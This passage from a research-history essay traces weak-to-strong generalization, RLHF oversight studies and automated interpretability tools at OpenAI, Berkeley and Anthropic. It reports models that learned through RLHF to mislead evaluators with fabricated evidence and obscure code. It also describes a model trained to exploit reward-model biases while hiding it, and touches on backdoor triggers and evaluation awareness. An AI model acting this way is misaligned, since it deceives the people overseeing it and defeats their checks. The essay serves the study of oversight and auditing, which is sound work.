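Burns and colleagues described two ways in which their results might be too optimistic. First, imitating people may be easier than imitating small models. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a superhuman one could probably predict human mistakes very well and repeat them. The student models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models. To the researchers' surprise, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

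They tested an extreme case in which every question included a sentence stating the weak supervisor's answer, much as Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's opinions in their CCS experiments. The student then only had to repeat that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

In another test, they compared two kinds of label error at the same error rate. Students trained on randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than those labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. Students hardly improved on their labels when the errors came from a simpler model that the students could reproduce exactly. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what its student will learn, and nobody yet knew which kind of error human supervision of a superhuman model would resemble.

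The second weakness is that GPT-4 may have already learned the skill in pretraining. Its training data included people's discussions of ethics, science and grammar, so the weak labels may only have brought out answers it had already learned. A superhuman skill would have no human examples in the training data and might be harder to bring out. The picture experiment partly addresses this worry, because its two student networks had learned from images without any labels and still recovered 42 and 58 percent of the gap. But people can classify those pictures easily, so the experiment does not test knowledge that no person has.

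Both problems make the measurements hard to extend to superhuman models, though neither affects the measurements themselves. Extending them is also hard because nobody can calculate a PGR without correct labels. When a listener asked how developers would know that a future model had generalized as its supervisors intended, Burns suggested checking whether several very different generalizations fit the same training labels, and not trusting the result if they did. He described this as mostly future work.

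### Robustness, noisy labels or oversight?

The first main disagreement between the three views is whether lab papers pose their problems as distribution shift. The introduction to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is about oversight. It describes an assistant that writes a million lines of code no person can check, and poses the problem of how weak supervisors can control models much smarter than themselves. The related work section classifies the technical problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, in which models learn from unreliable labels. Robustness appears mainly as a source of methods.

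The appendix on easy and hard problems addresses the question directly. It calls that setup "a classic covariate shift problem", and says the main experiments focus more on "concept shift and noisy labels". Covariate shift is the case from the 2016 agenda in which only the inputs change. The main experiments do roughly the reverse. Training and test questions come from the same dataset, but the supervisor's labels differ from the correct ones. In the agenda's notation,

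p₀(x) = p*(x), but p₀(y | x) ≠ p*(y | x).

This is still a difference between two distributions, as a supporter of continuity could point out, but a definition that broad would include any dataset with systematic labelling mistakes. Almost all of the Berkeley group's tests from 2019 to 2021 changed the images and kept the labels correct.

The reference list also supports a separate origin. It omits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the two agendas that provide the main evidence for continuity, as well as the group's image test sets and Burns and Steinhardt's 2021 paper. It does include three earlier papers by Hendrycks, two on how pretraining improves robustness and one on corrupted labels, but Steinhardt co-authored none of them.

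*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the method to Christiano's earlier *iterated distillation and amplification*. Unlike the OpenAI experiment, that scheme first gives the supervisor help to make better judgements than it could alone. A new model then learns from those judgements.

Some of the robustness expertise came from Izmailov, who took his doctorate at New York University rather than Berkeley and studied out-of-distribution generalization, among other subjects. He had co-written papers on two techniques that the OpenAI paper draws on: averaging a model's weights during training, and retraining only a network's last layer to stop it relying on spurious cues.

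The second of these provides the best link to robustness in the results. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple probe trained on GPT-4-family activations with correct labels reached 72 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82 percent. The probe reached 78 percent when the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the activations. Izmailov and two colleagues had reported something similar for spurious cues, where a network with very biased outputs still represented the right features well.

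The acknowledgements do show personal influence from Berkeley. Burns thanked Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Christiano for "many formative discussions over the years", and Erik Jones and Ruiqi Zhong commented on drafts. In his December talk, Burns also said that many ideas from robustness research could carry over to the problem. As evidence that superhuman models might arrive soon, he cited MMLU, a test that he and Hendrycks had designed to be very hard and that models had solved in about three years. MMLU therefore helped motivate the research, but the research question didn't come from it.

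On the first crux, this fuller evidence still favours a separate origin over continuity. The link to robustness is mostly one of methods, several of which came from outside Steinhardt's group.

### When a student should surpass its supervisor

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) later named two mechanisms that may explain the effect. In *pseudo-label correction*, the student overrules wrong labels in its training data. In *coverage expansion*, the student extends what it has learned to cases that the supervisor's labels do not cover well. For example, suppose a supervisor can recognize mushrooms only in sunlight. A student that corrects the supervisor's mistakes on sunny pictures shows pseudo-label correction, and one that also succeeds at dusk shows coverage expansion. Coverage expansion is much closer to the Berkeley group's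 research.

Sun (2024) gave a talk, *Transfer learning for weak-to-strong generalization*, at a workshop on domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model over to new kinds of data. Sun presented a proof that weak-to-strong generalization is possible if weak supervision elicits latent knowledge from a pretrained model. This supports the intuition of Burns and colleagues that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student anything new. Sun also treats the problem as related to distribution shift, which the OpenAI paper mostly does not.

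*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error in classification. The main obstacles turn out to be the quality of the supervisor and the training objective itself, so a student should not train for too long on weak labels. This matches the early-stopping results at OpenAI. For regression, where a model predicts quantities instead of classes, the paper proves that under certain assumptions

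student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The inequality is appealing because anyone can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But it does not hold in general, since a student that disagreed at random would usually do worse than its supervisor. Its usefulness depends on whether its assumptions hold for a given model, which is hard to check on tasks where people lack correct answers.

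Burns and colleagues also found, using chess puzzles, that training on easy problems may not help with much harder ones, even when every label is correct. They measured difficulty by each puzzle's Elo rating, which is based on how people fare against it, and trained models on correct solutions to puzzles below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

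Large models trained on easy examples of language tasks often did well across the full range of difficulty, so the chess result may not apply everywhere. But developers of superhuman systems are likely to face both problems at once, because they will have reliable labels only for easier tasks and unreliable labels for the tasks people find hard. In February 2024, Burns still listed as an open question how to trust a model's behaviour out of distribution.

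### RLHF and human evaluators

The OpenAI experiments also stopped before the last stage of RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a reward model predicts preferences but did not train an assistant against it, and they asked whether a reward model with a high PGR would withstand that training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the full procedure with real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Steinhardt and three Anthropic researchers were co-authors, and Zhong's affiliation is listed in the paper as Berkeley. Jiaxin Wen, then at Tsinghua University, later led the research on Internal Coherence Maximization at Anthropic.

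They distinguished three rewards: what developers want, such as a correct answer; what a person with limited time approves; and an automatic stand-in for that person's approval, which is what training uses. A model that exploits flaws in the third reward may also fool people if the stand-in shares their weaknesses.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer. The other wrote programs for APPS, a coding benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and others had built. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one on ordinary user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct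 judgements.

Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but evaluators approved of the outputs more often. The "wrong outputs approved" columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
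| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent or select convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result.

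The researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward also agreed with human judgements about as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). Both facts weaken a possible objection that the reward invites cheating. The objection applies even less to the general question-answering reward, which came from an ordinary source of preference data. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the misleading behaviour.

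The time limits are a more serious problem. Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and people with more time or skill might have been harder to mislead. The study also used small models and only two kinds of task. It shows that ordinary RLHF can make people worse at judging a model, but not how often this happens with commercial assistants.

It also exposes an assumption behind PGR, which is that the supervisor's error rate stays fixed. This holds in the OpenAI experiments, where the supervisor labels the data once. Here the supervisor became weaker during training, because what the model learned raised the evaluators' error rate.

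The researchers also failed to detect the problem from a model's activations. They tried a probing method that had separated correct from incorrect programs almost perfectly in an earlier model, which developers had deliberately trained to write bad code when given a trigger. On the researchers' own programming model, the method did little better than chance. They tested only this one approach, but the result suggests that success on deliberately built examples is not enough to judge a detector by.

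### Iterative label refinement

By January 2025, Steinhardt's group had extended the OpenAI setup from classification to writing text, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). They credited Burns and colleagues with the phenomenon and cited the 2016 agenda for scalable oversight, not for distributional shift. (Yaowen Ye is a different person from Haotian Ye, who worked on CCS.) In this case OpenAI influenced Berkeley, two years after Burns's last paper there with Steinhardt.

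Developers usually train an assistant first on demonstrations, or examples of good answers for it to imitate, and then on comparisons between pairs of its own answers. Ye and colleagues made both kinds of data unreliable by having a small model produce them. They trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on this data and tested them on mathematics problems, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests.

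After the first stage, every student outperformed the small model that had written its demonstrations, but fell well short of a student trained on correct demonstrations. The second stage used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and brought little or no further improvement.

Ye and colleagues traced this to a tradeoff in setting how far DPO lets the model move from its starting point. A loose limit let the model exploit mistakes in the comparisons, while a tight one prevented this but also stopped the model from unlearning errors it had copied from the demonstrations. With perfectly reliable comparisons, a loose limit worked best and DPO improved the model, so the unreliable feedback was at least part of the cause.

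Their alternative, *iterative label refinement* (ILR), uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not train on. A model tested on its own training questions would tend to repeat the mistakes it had learned from them.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to choose between each old answer and the new one.
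4. Replace the old answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15 percent of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

According to the paper, the dataset improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also requires new answers that are about as good as the old ones. For example, if a supervisor chooses correctly 60 percent of the time across 100 pairs with one right answer each, and the new answer is right in 50 pairs, the dataset gains 30 right answers and loses 20. If the new answer is right in only 10 pairs, the dataset gains 6 and loses 36. The method's second step therefore depends on weak-to-strong generalization, because the students' answers to unfamiliar questions must be nearly as good as the demonstrations they learned from, or better.

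ILR did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size tested. Its advantage on mathematics was larger when the student had 70 billion parameters than when it had 7 billion. The supervisor's comparisons were necessary, since replacing answers without them made the model worse.

The researchers repeated the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. ILR again improved faster than DPO, but people accepted fewer new answers in the second round, perhaps because the answers had become harder to judge or were no longer clearly better.

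Ye and colleagues did not test RLHF with a separate reward model, so these results may not extend to it. The human study was also easier than the situation it was meant to represent, because people compared the answers well even under time pressure. On harder tasks, they might pick the better answer no more than half the time. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators' accuracy fell below half in one of three settings after RLHF, though those evaluators judged single answers instead of comparing two.

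## Automated interpretability at OpenAI, Berkeley and Anthropic

People who can't judge a model's answers may still learn something by looking inside the model. A large language model has too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use *automated interpretability*, in which one AI model describes in words what the parts or activations of another represent. OpenAI, Steinhardt's circle and Anthropic have all worked on this. The link between Berkeley and Anthropic is unusually easy to trace here because Anthropic's researchers trained models on a dataset that Steinhardt's group had made.

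### OpenAI's explanations of neurons

A *neuron* in a language model is a unit within a layer. It outputs one number, its activation, for each token of text. If a neuron has high activations on "striker", "referee" and "penalty", it may respond to football. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading examples themselves.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do the reading. Their subject was GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they took every neuron through three steps:

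1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, along with its activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. Using only the explanation, it predicts the activation on each token of some test text.
3. The researchers score the explanation by comparing the predicted activations with the real ones, usually by their correlation. A perfect match scores 1.

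Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe a stricter score that the team also tried. It measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations. If D_sim is the average change when they substitute the simulated activations, and D_mean is the change when they substitute the neuron's average, then

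score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean.

If using the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and using the simulation shifts them by 0.02, the explanation scores 0.8. This test took a lot of computing power, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

In a summary under the same title, OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also fell in later layers and in larger subject models, which was a bad sign because OpenAI hoped to use the method on its largest models.

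The team had more success with *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They alternated between explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. In layer 10, the directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Part of this improvement is expected, because the procedure adjusts each direction to raise its score.

OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations described only which text activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or help to count sentences. OpenAI added that even a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on out-of-distribution text because it describes a correlation.

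None of the ten authors is a known member of the Berkeley group. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nick Cammarata had the initial idea and William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring. The acknowledgements include Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, among others, but not Steinhardt or any of his former students. Jan Leike, Jeff Wu and Leo Gao later worked with Burns on weak-to-strong generalization.

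### Describing differences between texts

The Berkeley group had published a related method 16 months earlier. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), by Zhong, Snell, Dan Klein and Steinhardt, presented a way to find a sentence that describes how two sets of text differ.

Call the two sets D₀ and D₁. The aim is to find a description s, such as "is about sports", that fits texts from D₁ more often than texts from D₀. If D₁ contains the texts that activate a neuron, s describes the neuron. If D₀ is the training data and D₁ the test data, s describes the distribution shift. Let h_s(x₁, x₀) equal 1 if people would say that x₁ fits s better than x₀ does, and 0 otherwise. The best description is the one with the highest

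CA(s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)],

where x₁ and x₀ are random texts from D₁ and D₀. Asking people about every pair would be expensive, so Zhong and colleagues used one model to propose descriptions and another to verify them:

1. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and picks out texts that are especially typical of each.
2. The proposer, GPT-3, reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the second group compares with the first. Repeating this with different texts gives 60 candidates.
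3. The verifier, a question-answering model, reads one text from each set and judges whether a candidate fits the first better than the second. It does this for 400 random pairs, and then the system outputs the five best candidates.

The verifier considers each pair in both orders. With V equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the estimate for one pair is

½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1].

A verifier that answers "yes" to everything gives ½(1 − 1 + 1) = 0.5, so indiscriminate "yes" answers can't make a bad description look good. The proposer's descriptions need a check of this kind because the proposer receives only ten texts and may base a description on an incidental feature of one of them.

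Neither model had been built for this task, so the researchers fine-tuned both. They wrote 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 generate texts to fit them, paid people to remove the texts that didn't fit, and trained the models on the rest. They tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the difference between the two classes. They rated its output by hand without knowing which version had produced it. The table shows the number of tasks in which the best of five descriptions matched or nearly matched a human one.

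| System | Same meaning | Close | Share of 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) alone | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| With the verifier | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| With the verifier and a fine-tuned proposer | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| The same with a 175-billion-parameter proposer | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| Proposer that only repeats its training descriptions | 5 | 5 | 19% |

Verification alone raised the share from 7 to 31 percent, and the last row of the table shows that memorized descriptions cannot explain the rest. The table counts only the best of five suggestions, so a user would still have to choose among them.

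Some of the descriptions were better than the human ones. Researchers had been using one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films, which is where the dataset's makers had found the sentences. In a spam dataset, it described spam as containing more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own work messages that contained links. It marked all ten as spam, and none after they removed the links. This test is strong evidence because it checks what the description implies about a model's behaviour, not just how well it fits the data.

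They also described several distribution shifts in words. For example, they distinguished a dataset whose sentences came from image captions from a similar dataset by saying that it "describes a picture". In the group's earlier image experiments, researchers could measure how much accuracy fell on French shopfronts but had to guess why. A sentence about what changed gives them something to check. However, one short sentence may not capture several differences at once, people disagree about what words such as "offensive" mean, and the verifier was bad at spotting hyperlinks, which a simple rule can detect.

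This paper is some of the best evidence for the continuity view, because its tool served both robustness and oversight. Zhong and colleagues cited the group's work on unforeseen attacks as a reason to monitor differences between training and test data. They also hoped that descriptions of those differences would help people oversee complicated systems, and cited the 2016 agenda on this point.

It is less clear whether Zhong and colleagues' paper influenced OpenAI's. In both, one model writes a description and another tests it, and OpenAI had given the Berkeley researchers access to GPT-3. But Zhong and colleagues only suggested applying their method to neurons and did not try it. They also cited a 2022 paper that had already described the neurons of image models in words, so the idea had more than one source.

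### LatentQA and Transluce

One author of that 2022 paper, Sarah Schwettmann, later worked with Steinhardt at Transluce. Its researchers built on OpenAI's procedure in 2024, but fine-tuned both the explainer and the simulator instead of prompting GPT-4. Schwettmann had also co-led MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on neurons in image models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, MAIA generates or edits a picture, observes the neuron's response, and uses the result to plan another test. It can therefore detect a wrong early guess, whereas OpenAI's fixed three-step procedure could do so only with an added round of revision.

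In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt moved from single neurons to the activations of a whole layer. Their task, LatentQA, is to answer open-ended questions about what a model's activations represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes how they trained a *decoder*, a language model that takes activations as input:

1. Give the target model a prompt that fixes some property of its behaviour, and record its activations. In one example, the prompt requests a logical paradox about quantum mechanics.
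2. Have another language model write a question and answer based on the prompt. Here the question was how the assistant engages the user, and the answer was that it presents such paradoxes.
3. Fine-tune the decoder to give this answer when it receives the activations and the question, but not the prompt.

Earlier methods inserted activations into an unmodified language model and let it continue the text. Such a model was trained on words, so an activation from the middle of a network is out-of-distribution input. Fine-tuning reduces this problem. The main concern in the survey is whether the decoder generalizes to new cases. Its training examples cover properties written into prompts, but people most want to find goals that were never written down.

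### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the decoders more general in *Activation Oracles* (2025), work they described as building directly on LatentQA. Earlier decoders had done narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believes about its user, and researchers had tested them on similar tasks. Karvonen and colleagues trained their decoders, which they called *activation oracles*, on more varied material and tested them on tasks very different from the training.

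The standard recipe combines the LatentQA dataset, a set of yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting the text just before or after the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with LatentQA and the text-prediction task. It proposes a better set of conversations, text that the target model wrote, and activations from several layers and positions at once. It concludes that the largest gains would probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

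Anthropic had published one a month earlier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pointed out that decoders like LatentQA's can learn only from cases where researchers already know what the activations encode. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by translating an activation into words and back again. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model:

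- The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description z, up to about 500 tokens long.
- The *reconstructor* reads only the description and outputs an activation, AR(z).

Training adjusts both parts to minimize the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The researchers report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

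FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, and in some early runs they became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty that kept the descriptions readable, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

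The tool helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. The team suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but not their answers, and then found training data that matched this. They also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

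NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cited Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's work and used their dataset to turn several versions of the verbalizer into activation oracles. These all beat an oracle trained only on the dataset, but oracles first trained on the simpler task of reproducing the preceding text often did as well as the verbalizer-based ones with less computing power. Pan had gone to xAI, so no alumnus brought the dataset to Anthropic.

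Erik Jones, who moved from the group to Anthropic, is one of seven people thanked for early conversations and writing that inspired the work. Two of the others, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, had proposed a similar design in 2023. Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method as a fellow at Anthropic, and at least three NLA authors had worked on activation oracles. Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations, so NLAs are at least as closely connected through people to that project as to the Berkeley group.

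### Tests for false descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit OpenAI's explanation of it, and only on those. Among the neurons with the best scores, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, where 1 is perfect, so neurons were often inactive on text that fitted the explanation and active on text that did not. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they played the causal role the explanations implied.

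The scoring method may be part of the problem. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, warned that simulation scores favour recall over precision, so explanations that are too broad can score well. The group also made the process much cheaper, estimating that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found signs of social emotion because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argued that several interpretability methods have a similar weakness, since they can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have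 learned nothing. They recommended testing each explanation against specific alternatives. A simple version is to run the same method on a random network and discard any finding that also appears there.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a further problem with decoders that answer questions, called text inversion. An activation contains traces of the nearby text, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader of the transcript could. A right answer would then give no evidence about the model's own thinking. The same doubt applies to several scores in the NLA paper, because the researchers expected a language model with the full text to do well on those tests.

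Hints in a question can also influence an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions, the oracles' scores rose or fell by as much as 10 percent. One oracle invented an explanation about a memorable brand name when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. An NLA isn't asked a question, so it can't be influenced by such hints, which is one reason the researchers gave more weight to its unprompted output.

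NLA descriptions also contain false claims. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the descriptions' claims with the text given to the target model. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved. Similarly, a low CCS loss did not guarantee that a probe had found the truth.

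True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this effect varied too much to settle individual cases. Both differences helped the researchers judge claims about the text, but nobody could check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

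The researchers also worried that the two parts of an NLA might develop a private code, giving words hidden meanings that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't see. To test this, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A stronger test is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended with "mouse" or "house".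 But the method worked only about half the time, and adding anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoided this objection. The model was asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The evidence is still limited because the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not appear when the team repeated the test through Anthropic's public service.

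The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

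Auditors with an NLA could find this out without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders, a rival tool, did not reliably help. The NLA's training text did not contain the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, which had learned from them. The researchers concluded that they had elicited the model's latent knowledge. Even general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?" sometimes led the NLA to name the Oxford study, which partly answers the text-inversion objection.

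The result had several limits. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and auditors with an NLA did not find significantly more of the 47 behaviours than auditors without one. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, they found the answer quickly and the NLA added nothing. The team had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, though they checked the new rules against 22 hand-graded reports and then left the rules unchanged.

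### The return to single neurons

The poor scores of 2023 had helped turn researchers away from neurons. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

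Steinhardt was among those who reopened the question. He and Schwettmann co-wrote *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as a sparse autoencoder's features. The team used neurons directly to trace *circuits*, the groups of parts that together produce a behaviour.

The OpenAI project, which started from Cammarata's idea, had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" in a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the positive and negative sides count separately. Cammarata attributed much of the apparent confusion to growth,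 as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

The two percentages come from different models and do not measure progress on the same test. Cammarata acknowledged that the newer one depends on what counts as a single job and on how many weak activations are included. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

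Cammarata and four colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published fuller tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. They then used the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
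- Simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off. This applies to strong activations only.
- The descriptions helped the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests address two of OpenAI's criticisms of its own 2023 explanations, that they ignored a neuron's effects and might fail on new kinds of text. Distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is a much easier task, so the 95 percent figure is less impressive than it looks.

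Tigges and colleagues also found, in one model, that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the relevant layers raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as size increased, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction of a large model therefore requires examining many more neurons, though this does not refute the claim that most neurons have one job.

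Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view of neurons by looking at their output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Dunlap earned a doctorate at Berkeley, but not under Steinhardt.

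One of their examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. A description of what activates this neuron would list two unrelated subjects, but its output can be described in a single word. Transluce's automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent figure is therefore compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

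In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

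## Predicting and finding rare failures at Anthropic

Neuron-based tools can help an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model, but some failures are so rare that an audit may never trigger them. Erik Jones worked on automated searches for model failures at Berkeley, then on predicting and finding rare ones at Anthropic.

### Jones's research at Berkeley

Jones was working on robustness before he joined Steinhardt's group. He earned two degrees at Stanford, and dblp lists a 2020 paper on defending against deliberate typos that he wrote with Percy Liang, Steinhardt's doctoral adviser.

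At Berkeley he turned from defending models to finding their failures. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) treated auditing as a search problem. An auditor specifies a kind of failure, such as an inoffensive prompt with an offensive continuation, and an algorithm searches for a prompt and output that fit it. The search found derogatory statements about celebrities, and French prompts that a model continued in English.

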